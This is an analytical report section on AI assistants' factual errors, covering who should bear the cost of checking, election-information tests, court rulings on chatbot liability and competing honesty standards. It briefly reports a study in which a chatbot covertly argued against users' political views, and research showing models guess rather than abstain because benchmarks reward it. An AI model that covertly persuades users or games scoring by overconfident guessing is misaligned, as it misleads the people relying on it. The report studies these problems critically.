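Warren and colleagues chose their three topics partly because users attach different importance to knowing whether an AI is right about them. Participants rated medical answers as slightly less accurate (3.60) than answers about gardening (3.73) or physics (3.75). The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers didn't differ reliably between topics, so participants seem to have been more suspicious of medical answers in general rather than better at spotting wrong ones. The wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a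 day, five times the correct dose. But no participant was going to take the drug because of the screenshot, so their own stakes were the same for every question. The medical answers also advised consulting a professional, which alone could have lowered their ratings.

Every question in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was worth 10 pence, so we would expect participants to treat the questions alike. Their consistency doesn't show that they would ignore a difference in stakes. Someone who opened no pages for 10 pence might well open several before choosing a medicine.

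The best evidence that stakes affect everyday checking is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) analysed written answers from an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38 per cent said they always verified the output, 51 per cent did so selectively and 11 per cent didn't. A quarter described basing the decision to check on the likely consequences of a mistake. They mentioned checking material for university essays or work, but not simple facts or information that didn't matter to them personally.

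One participant came close to restating the inequality. They were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if the answer seemed illogical, and if they didn't know enough to judge it. The first two conditions correspond to a larger $L$ and a larger $p$. The third matters because a search adds most when thinking alone would catch few errors.

These accounts fit the modest effects in experiments that paid people to avoid mistakes, but they probably overstate how much people check. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and a quarter of the participants were students, who have particular reasons to say that they check. Some participants claimed to verify everything but also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. The mismatch between what people said and did in Yazan and colleagues' study also suggests that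 people overstate their checking.

Another participant reported trusting the information completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This may just be a loose way of describing when an answer is good enough to use. Taken literally, it means that when stakes are low, the user has less to lose from a mistake and also thinks a mistake is less likely. Low stakes don't make the answer more accurate, however.

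## Who should bear the cost of checking

The search in the earlier one-user example took a dollar's worth of time and caught four out of five errors. If an answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost the user $5, that search saves 20 cents on average, so a user who skips it isn't careless.

But an assistant gives answers like this to many people. If none of them has a good reason to check, the errors will get through unless someone else prevents them.

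### Ten million answers

Suppose 10 million people each receive one such answer. Half a million of the answers are wrong, and if nobody checks, the errors cost $2.5 million. If everybody searched, they would avoid $2 million of that loss but spend $10 million worth of time. If the developer halved the error rate, users would avoid $1.25 million of the loss without doing anything.

The table adds users' losses from errors to the value of the time they spend checking. It leaves out what the developer spends on reducing errors.

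| | $5 lost per error | $100 lost per error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Everybody checks | $10.5 million | $20 million |
| Developer halves errors, nobody checks | $1.25 million | $25 million |
| Developer halves errors, everybody checks | $10.25 million | $15 million |

When an error costs $5, halving the errors is worthwhile if the developer can do it for less than $1.25 million, or 12.5 cents an answer. When an error costs $100, universal checking does more good than halving the errors. Halving them is then worth $25 million if nobody checks but only $5 million if everybody does, because users would have caught four-fifths of the removed errors themselves. Universal checking becomes the better option at about $67 per error if the developer's correction is free, and at a lower cost per error if it isn't.

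Quicker checks also change the result. With $5 at stake, checking every answer is worthwhile if each check takes less than 20 cents' worth of time, and it is better than halving the errors for free if each check takes less than 7.5 cents' worth. Some errors would also take more time to correct at the source than they waste. If 1,000 people a year ask about the bridge and each loses ten seconds by believing the wrong date, they lose under three hours in total, and a developer could easily spend longer than that finding the right date.

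The weakest assumption is that everyone has the same $5 at stake. Suppose instead that 99 users in 100 would lose nothing and the hundredth would lose $500. Errors would still cost $2.5 million in total, but the 100,000 people with something to lose could avoid $2 million of that by spending $100,000 worth of time on searches. That would save more than halving the errors, even if halving them cost nothing. These users also know what they plan to do with the answer, which the developer usually doesn't. The case for making the developer responsible is therefore strongest when losses are small and fairly even.

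The developer can also make users' checks more worthwhile. In the earlier example of useful hedges, the assistant expressed doubt about a tenth of its answers, and 30 per cent of those were wrong. With $5 at stake, searching after a hedge takes a dollar's worth of time and saves an expected $1.20. A user who sensibly leaves most answers unchecked should therefore still check the hedged ones.

### What the sum leaves out

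The calculation treats the 500,000 errors as separate, but an assistant may give thousands of people the same wrong answer. That makes errors easier to correct, since one change can remove thousands of them, but harder to notice. If 1,000 townspeople each misremember the bridge's date, they will disagree and somebody may look it up, but they won't have that disagreement to prompt them if they all get 1931 from an assistant.

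People also repeat what they have learned. Suppose everyone who believes a false claim convinces an average of $r$ other people, who go on to do the same. If $r$ is less than one, each original error produces

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

believers. If $r$ is one half, that makes two believers, and universal checking by the original users would prevent $4 million of losses instead of $2 million. It would still cost $10 million. Checking would pay for itself only if $r$ were above 0.8, so that each error reached more than five people. But even then the individual user would have no selfish reason to check, because most of the benefit would go to others.

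Some users know that others will rely on them. A reporter who checks the archive for ten minutes before printing the bridge's date may spare thousands of readers a mistake. The walker isn't careless to skip that search, but the reporter may be, even if a wrong date would do the reporter no harm.

A few careful users can protect everyone else only if their corrections reach the developer. Suppose one user in 100 checks an answer, four in five checks of a wrong answer catch the error, and one in ten users who find an error reports it. A wrong answer that 10,000 people receive will produce about eight reports. If only 50 people receive it, the chance of even one report is about 4 per cent. Common errors can therefore get corrected while obscure ones remain, and an assistant may well be worst at obscure questions.

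Reporting an error doesn't guarantee a quick correction either. In a case before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, two publishing companies complained that Google's AI-written search summaries linked them to scams. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They used the form. Eight days after the first letter, a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The publishers had lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a walker who notices the wrong date on a plaque has little reason to fill in a form.

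### Quality that users can't judge

Economists distinguish products by when buyers can judge their quality. A buyer can judge the colour of a coat before paying for it and the taste of a meal after eating it. The buyer of a credence good may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. A driver whose mechanic replaces a part often can't tell whether the old one needed replacing, because the car runs well either way.

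People can judge some of an assistant's answers by using them, for example by running a program or baking a cake from a recipe. The bridge's date is a credence good for the walker, who can't tell from using the answer whether it was right. Someone who asks 20 such questions a week will get about one wrong answer a week from an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, and about one a fortnight from one that is right 97.5 per cent of the time. If they never discover the errors, the two assistants will seem equally good.

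Competition therefore gives developers more reason to improve things users notice, such as speed and pleasant wording, than to improve accuracy. The comparison with the mechanic is partly unfair because mechanics profit from unnecessary repairs, while a developer usually earns nothing extra from a wrong date. The likelier problem is that developers spend too little on preventing errors nobody notices. Published tests can help, as inspections do with mechanics, but only for the kinds of questions testers ask.

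Sandra Wachter argues in the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) that current legal rules encourage companies to limit their liability and maximise profit instead of making models more truthful.

That news release accompanied *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call the problem "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident and helpful answers that contain factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information. The term comes partly from Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. Careless speech doesn't require an intent to deceive, as disinformation does, or damage to someone's reputation, as libel does. Wachter and colleagues worry more about small inaccuracies and oversimplifications, which can convince even experts, than about spectacular fabrications.

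Wachter and colleagues think these mistakes will gradually degrade science, education and shared knowledge, and also make knowledge more uniform as many people receive the same simplified account. The sum in dollars leaves out this kind of harm. A one-sided explanation of a war may never harm the student who learns it, but it harms a country if every student learns the same one. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such harms are hard to measure, so their prediction of long-term decline remains unconfirmed.

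"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds few duties to tell the truth in European law, and those mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state institutions. It proposes that companies providing language models have a new legal duty to reduce careless speech. They would have to align their models with reliable sources and represent a range of sources where these differ. Such a duty would cover the answer the walker received, which causes too little harm for anyone to sue over.

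### Voting information

Election questions test the argument because the stakes for one voter are so much smaller than the stakes for all voters combined. A voter who misses a registration deadline loses one vote, which will almost certainly not change the result, but thousands of missed deadlines might.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven AI systems before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked common questions exactly as Google's autocomplete worded them. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot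 in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives an example from the NPR story, in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

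Other tests differ on how common such errors are. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12 per cent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated and another 16 per cent were incomplete or unclear. But the news site CyberScoop describes 2026 retests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models made no errors. One of them, ChatGPT, still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9 per cent of the time. Error rates seem to depend heavily on the questions, the system and whether the testers count an omission as an error.

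Small errors could matter in a close election. Suppose a million people in one state ask about voting, 5.9 per cent get an answer that could mislead them, and a tenth of those fail to vote as a result. That makes 5,900 lost votes. If those votes would have split 52 to 48 between two candidates, the first candidate loses a net 236 votes. If the split is 70 to 30, the net loss is 2,360, enough to reverse a very close result. An uneven split is possible if one party's supporters prefer a particular assistant, or if the errors concern only certain districts. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, since none of these tests measured whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

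Checking is easy in the voting case, unlike in the bridge case. The state's election website gives the deadline, so a check takes a minute or two and catches nearly every error. Assistants could encourage this by linking to the site, but in the retests CyberScoop describes, they did so less than 40 per cent of the time. A developer can also remove many errors at once. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials and updates during the election period.

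Refusing to answer avoids errors but leaves all the work to users. Innovating for the Public Good counted refusals, failures and missing answers together and found them in 32 per cent of responses to voting questions in Spanish and 14 per cent of responses to the same questions in English. Only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. Spanish speakers therefore had to look elsewhere more often and got less help doing so.

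Even correct answers can discourage voters if they conflict with other information. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) warned that hundreds of small mistakes could cause a "steady erosion of the truth" and make some people give up because voting seemed too complicated. The testers did not observe this effect, but it is close to what Wachter and colleagues fear.

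### Whether small harms add up

Repeated small influences may have less effect than people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested 3,160 people with a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive moved it by 21 points, which is large even compared with the attitude shifts of 10 points or more found in earlier studies cited in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

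The experiment counts against the idea that an assistant can steadily wear down people's opinions without their noticing, which makes the more sweeping predictions about careless speech less likely. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because the participants already had a view on the policy that conflicted with the chatbot's arguments. The walker, who has no view about when the bridge opened, can form one from a single answer.

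Harms can also add up across many people without accumulating in any one person. The $2.5 million in the calculation comes from half a million people making one mistake each, which an experiment on repeated exposure doesn't test. A 1-point shift could also matter if it affected everyone in a close election, though an assistant that made random errors wouldn't push everyone in the same direction.

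Another objection, a moral one, is that a million trivial losses never amount to one serious loss. It may be true that no number of wasted minutes would justify letting someone die, but the choice here is usually between small losses and small costs. If the developer spends $1 million on halving the errors and passes this on to users, each answer costs 10 cents more. Anyone who refuses to add up the $5 losses should also refuse to add up the 10-cent price rises, and an average saving of 12.5 cents per answer is still worth more than 10 cents. The objection is stronger if the money or staff would otherwise go towards preventing a few severe errors, such as dangerous medical advice, because a developer could then have good reason to leave minor errors like the bridge's date uncorrected.

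### Warnings and the duty to check

Developers can reply that users know assistants make mistakes because a notice on the screen tells them so. Wachter and colleagues collected several such notices. Google told Gemini users to double-check its responses and offered a button to help, but the help page warned that this feature could make mistakes too.

Even a user who believes such a notice may have no reason to obey it. With a 5 per cent chance of error and $5 at stake, a search still costs more than it saves. A notice that appears with every answer also doesn't help users choose which ones to check. It can correct the belief that an assistant is always right, which is useful to people with a lot at stake. For everyone else, it mainly serves the company, which can point to it when something goes wrong. Targeted instruction may do more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect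 against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from such instruction, but resisting persuasion is different from spotting a factual error such as a wrong date.

Courts have disagreed about how much checking to expect from readers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

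The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have discovered the error with one click. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. If reading the page took a dollar's worth of time and was sure to reveal the mistake, checking was worthwhile at any chance of error above about one in 650. The tribunal asked instead whether Moffatt had acted reasonably, and found no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. It called it "a remarkable submission" for Air Canada to suggest that the airline wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers.

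A Georgia court expected more of the reader in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's view that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the claim "without attempting to verify it". Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew that it sometimes invented things. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed.

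The decisions can be reconciled because their facts differ. Air Canada was describing its own policy to a customer, who relied on the answer and lost money. Riehl was asking a general-purpose assistant about somebody else, never believed the claim, and found out within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters admitted suffering no actual damages. ChatGPT also warned Riehl that it couldn't read the document, whereas the walker got no specific warning about the bridge. Riehl's warning was much more informative than a general notice because it gave him a reason to doubt that particular answer.

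The court also rejected the idea that OpenAI was negligent just because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes, reasoning that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. This fits the calculation, in which a developer should prevent errors only when prevention costs less than the harm. But Goldman points out that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat these claims, there would be little point in bringing them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give disclaimers so much weight. As people come to trust assistants more, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't take their answers as statements of fact.

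In May 2026, the Munich court took a stricter view of Google's responsibility, treating the AI summaries about the two publishers as Google's own statements and banning Google from repeating most of the disputed claims. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Google argued that users could check the results, but the court didn't accept that this was their responsibility. The linked pages never connected the publishers with the dubious companies, so a user could have confirmed the error only by reading all of them. Google has announced an appeal.

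Days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, partly because it thought users understood them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the two rulings and emphasises the Munich court's suggestion that a company may have to check a disputed summary against its sources after a complaint. Such a duty would make a careful user's report more useful to everyone else, without requiring the company to check every answer in advance.

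In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim over false accusations by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard. The Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) explains that the judge applied ordinary defamation law at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how far users should have checked Bard's answers.

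Stricter liability also has drawbacks. Techdirt suggests that some companies might withdraw their services from countries that follow the Munich court, which would deprive users of correct answers as well as wrong ones. And all these cases involve someone defending a reputation or seeking a refund. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes a long line of American cases that rejected liability for careless mistakes in publications, because publishers have no general duty to give strangers accurate information. Lawsuits are therefore unlikely to prevent many errors that cost each person a few dollars. A developer's written honesty rules may matter more for these errors.

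### Whether users would lose the habit

If developers do more of the checking, users may stop checking even when they should, much as students in the flight simulators missed events that a mostly accurate aid failed to announce.

Users can check less and still accept fewer errors. Suppose a developer halves the error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and users respond by no longer checking at all. They now accept errors in 2.5 per cent of answers, which is worse than before only if they used to catch more than half of the errors. If a search catches four errors in five, they would have had to check more than 62 per cent of answers by searching. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7 per cent of answers. Even if each of those challenges had worked as well as a search, users would have accepted errors in about 3.9 per cent of answers before the improvement, so they would still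 be better off after it.

A lower error rate could leave people with more at stake worse off. Suppose users run a search to check 90 per cent of answers about drug doses, and accept errors in 1.4 per cent of cases. If halving the error rate made them complacent and they checked only 40 per cent, they would accept errors in 1.7 per cent. Whether this would happen depends on how far the trust users build up on trivial questions carries over to serious ones. Yazan and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because the stakes were the same for every question.

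Leaving trivial errors in place would be a poor way to preserve the habit of checking, because a mistake the walker never discovers gives them no practice in noticing errors and no reason to check a drug dose more carefully.

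## What an assistant's honesty standard should require

Users won't check most answers, whatever developers do, so an honesty standard has to work for people like the walker, who read an answer and move on. Researchers and developers have proposed several standards, which are easiest to compare by applying them to a single question.

Suppose the walker asks when the bridge opened, and this time the assistant is 60 per cent confident that the answer is 1932 and 90 per cent confident that it is between 1930 and 1935. Both figures are well calibrated, so about six in ten of the answers it holds with 60 per cent confidence are right. The assistant can't look up the date, and the walker won't check it. As before, the bridge opened in 1934.

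### Honest and wrong

If the assistant answers "1932", it is wrong, but it may still be honest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. One judges truthfulness by comparing the statement with the world, and honesty by comparing it with the system's beliefs, if it has any. An assistant that believed 1932 but told the walker 1934 to make the bridge sound newer would be dishonest, even though its answer was correct.

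No honesty standard can tell the assistant about 1934. A standard can only determine whether the assistant's doubt reaches the walker.

Evans and colleagues think that a rule requiring only honesty would be too easy to get around. A developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. If training rewarded both honesty and some convenient falsehood, the system might come to believe the falsehood and then state it sincerely. A company can get a similar result by keeping its spokesperson misinformed. This report's definition of an honesty standard avoids part of this problem because it refers to what an assistant has reason to believe, so an assistant that sincerely states a falsehood still violates the standard if the evidence was against it.

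### Six standards and one bridge

The table gives an answer that each standard would allow, and what a walker who doesn't check would probably take from it.

| Standard | Permitted answer | What the walker believes |
|---|---|---|
| No lying | "It opened in 1932." | 1932, with little doubt |
| No negligent falsehood | "Probably 1932." | 1932, perhaps with some doubt |
| Calibrated wording | "1932, but I'm only about 60 per cent sure." | 1932, with more doubt if the number registers |
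| No misleading impression | "Between 1930 and 1935. I'm not sure of the year." | The first half of the 1930s |
| Inspectable support | "I think 1932, but I have no source. The county archive should have a record." | 1932, perhaps with some doubt |
| Abstention below 75 per cent | "I don't know." | Nothing new |

A ban on lying excludes very little. People usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. The assistant thinks 1932 is more likely than not, so stating "1932" without qualification isn't a lie. A stricter rule would let the assistant state only what it believes, but somebody would have to decide whether 60 per cent confidence counts as belief. If it does, the walker can still come away sure of a date that has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

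Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The assistant can recognise the risk from its own estimate. They add that even a statement that is more likely true than not could be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves, which seems to rule out the flat "1932". But they would also let the acceptable risk vary with the context, so a developer could argue that a 40 per cent risk is fine for a passing question about a bridge. The standard would then be loosest for the errors that users are least likely to catch.

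This standard covers some carelessness that a ban on lying would excuse. An assistant that sincerely believed the date was 1932 because it had overlooked the right one in a document the user had uploaded would be honest but negligent. The standard is difficult to apply because someone has to judge which statements are likely to be false. Few evaluators will have a record of an obscure bridge, and on political questions powerful groups may try to influence the verdict. Where evaluators can't settle a question, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing suitably tentative ones.

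Calibrated wording tells the walker how likely the date is to be right, but an assistant can be calibrated without being much help. Suppose an assistant gets 600 of 1,000 obscure dates right and attaches "60 per cent" to all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the number to pick out the wrong dates. Another assistant might put 90 per cent on 500 of its answers and 30 per cent on the rest, and get 450 and 150 right. It is just as well calibrated and far more informative. A good standard should therefore require wording that separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

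The rule against misleading impressions is broader, because it covers what an answer suggests as well as what it states. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its assistant to behave, Askell and Carlsmith rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Implicature is what speakers convey without saying it. Someone who gives an exact year usually implies that they have grounds for that precision, and adding that the work took three years strengthens the impression. Giving a range of years avoids implying more precision than the assistant can support.

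But readers interpret the same words differently. One walker may take "probably 1932" as a real warning, and another may take it as politeness. It also matters whether the standard covers every false impression or only those the assistant tries to create. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, so carelessly leaving the walker too sure of 1932 might not count as deception. It would still break their separate requirement that Claude not convey more confidence than it has.

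Inspectable support means showing what an answer is based on, or admitting that it is based on nothing the user can examine. This does little for the walker, who won't visit the archive, but more for the reporter and anyone auditing the assistant. The research on checking suggested that sources can even reassure people who never open them. Evans and colleagues hope that users will also question assistants directly, which they call truthfulness amplification. For instance, a user could ask whether a day's research would change the user's mind about an answer. Such questions could expose answers that are true but misleading, though only for users who think to ask.

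If the assistant abstains, the walker avoids believing a false date but does not learn that the bridge probably dates from the early 1930s. Under a fixed threshold of 75 per cent, the assistant withholds a claim it is 74 per cent confident in, just as it would at 4 per cent. It can still give a less precise answer that meets the threshold, because it is 90 per cent confident that the bridge dates from the early 1930s.

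### A penalty for wrong answers

Assistants may guess partly because of how developers test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

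Some errors originate earlier, in the model's initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model can make errors even if all of that text was correct, particularly about facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. The opening date of a small bridge is a similar fact.

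To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance that an answer is right is $q$, the expected score for giving it is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so the assistant should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. The assistant's expected score for "1932" is then $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it would score better by saying that it doesn't know.

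| Threshold | Points lost if wrong | Expected score for "1932" | Expected score for "between 1930 and 1935" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The last column is too generous because it gives the range as much credit as an exact date. Under that scoring, a vaguer answer such as "between 1800 and 2000" would do even better. Kalai and colleagues' ideal is behavioural calibration, which means that a model gives the most useful response in which its confidence is at least $t$. When $t$ is 0.75, that response could be the range.

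Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty for an error might reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their threshold therefore isn't meant to measure harm. They think arbitrary or even random thresholds would do, as long as the instructions state them.

Ordinary users don't say how confident an assistant should be before it answers, so the assistant has to apply its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that one open model, Gemma 27B, became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. A model with that threshold would probably tell the walker 1932.

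Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes a newer version of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns $t$. The best choice is the same as before, since at a threshold of 0.75 abstaining earns 0.75 and answering "1932" earns 0.6 on average. When Kalai and colleagues tested this rule on four leading models, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

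Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

The models may have lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon also ran a test in which the prompt stated the chance that a candidate answer was right. The models only had to compare that chance with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Larger models may do much better. But an assistant that often says "I don't know" may not be saying it about the right questions.

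### Whether higher stakes call for more evidence

A threshold of 75 per cent may seem too strict for the walker and too lax for someone asking about a drug dose. Some philosophers think that even knowledge depends on what is at stake.

Keith DeRose introduced the best-known examples in 1992. A man and his wife drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit their pay, but the queues are long. He suggests coming back on Saturday. When his wife asks whether the bank will be open, he says he knows it will, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, the couple have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He has the same evidence and feels just as confident, but he admits that he doesn't know and goes in to check.

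Both of his answers seem right, and philosophers explain this differently. DeRose thinks the word "know" has a stricter meaning in the second conversation, so the man doesn't contradict himself. Jason Stanley thinks knowledge itself depends on the knower's practical situation. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view from the principle that people can rely on what they know when deciding what to do. On their view, the man shouldn't rely on the bank being open when so much depends on it, so he doesn't know that it will be.

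On a more traditional view, he knows in both cases but would be unwise to say so, or to act on it, in the second. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, a 2019 international study, David Rose and colleagues found that stakes didn't affect ordinary people's judgments about who knows something. That weakens the case for Stanley's view, because much of its support comes from reactions to examples like the bank.

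If knowledge depends on the stakes, and Timothy Williamson is right that people should assert only what they know, then the stakes also affect what people may say. The man could properly tell a friend in the first case that the bank will be open, but not in the second. Williamson's rule excludes a flat "1932" at any stakes, because a 40 per cent chance of error is too high for knowledge on any of these views. The rule also requires more than high confidence. Someone who has only worked out the odds of a huge lottery doesn't know that a friend's ticket has lost and shouldn't flatly say so. They can say that it has almost certainly lost, just as the assistant can say that the bridge probably opened in 1932.

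Jennifer Lackey argues that what speakers say need only be reasonable for them to believe. In one of her examples, a teacher with creationist beliefs tells a class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she says, so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks she has done nothing wrong. This rule suits assistants better than Williamson's because it depends on the support for a claim, so nobody has to establish whether a language model has beliefs.

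None of these views directly gives an assistant a reason to be more careful with an engineer than with the walker. On Stanley's account, whether someone knows something depends on their own stakes, and the assistant loses nothing if the bridge's date is wrong, so it could always use the lowest standard. DeRose's account does better when users mention their worries, because that changes the conversation, but many users won't mention them. A standard that protects users has to consider their stakes, and this requirement is a moral one that doesn't follow from a theory of knowledge.

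### Many hearers with different stakes

The assistant usually can't see those stakes, because the walker and an engineer may type the same question. Suppose each gains 1 unit from a right date, but a wrong date loses the walker 0.2 units and the engineer 19. Under the earlier rule for when answering beats declining, the walker should use the date if it is more than 17 per cent likely to be right, and the engineer only if it is more than 95 per cent likely.

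If an assistant is 60 per cent confident and says "1932" without hedging, each walker who believes it gains an average of $0.6-0.4\times0.2=0.52$ units, and each engineer who believes it loses an average of 7. The next table gives the totals for 1,000 people who ask the same question.

| What the assistant does | 950 walkers and 50 engineers | 900 walkers and 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Says "1932" flatly | +144 | −232 |
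| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 |
| Says "1932, about 60 per cent sure", and everyone takes notice | +494 | +468 |

Whether the flat answer does more good than silence depends on the share of engineers, which the assistant doesn't know. If it assumed the highest possible stakes, it would have to decline nearly every question, since almost any fact could be important to someone. Saying how confident it is works better with either mix, because the walkers can use the date and the engineers can go to the archive. Even if half of the 50 engineers ignored the hedge, the total would still be 319.

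Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner, who helped originate the thesis that ChatGPT got wrong in Magnus's test, argued that scientists have to make value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on them, since the same finding may serve many purposes. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is correct.

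Rudner's point applies to the assistant too, because it must decide when its estimate of 60 per cent is good enough to report. But Jeffrey's approach suits a speaker with many unseen listeners. The assistant can judge the evidence for 1932 better than the user can, while the user is better placed to judge how much a mistake would matter.

The assistant could ask what the date is for, but that would annoy most people with a passing question. It can at least use what they have already mentioned, such as a load calculation.

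### A uniform minimum or a sliding scale

Evans and colleagues suggest that users may want stricter standards for legal information than for television recommendations, and that some minimum might still apply to all commercial uses. They reject a rule that forbids only damaging falsehoods because someone would have to trace the consequences of each statement, and the rule would miss many people who were harmed indirectly or never realised they had been misled. A rule that relaxed whenever the stakes looked low would be even harder to apply, since the assistant would have to predict the damage before it answered.

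At minimum, an assistant should never express more confidence than its evidence supports, whatever the stakes, and additional care should increase with the likely harm. Searching records, quoting a source and explaining the consequences of a mistake all take time, so it makes sense to do more of this for a question about a drug dose than for one about a bridge. Matching the wording to the evidence can be as simple as adding "probably", and knowing how confident the assistant is helps the person asking about the bridge as much as anyone else.

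The minimum honesty standard isn't enough by itself when the stakes are high. Telling a parent that a child's dose is "probably 500 milligrams" would be honest but possibly dangerous. The assistant should send the parent to a pharmacist because a wrong dose could harm the child.

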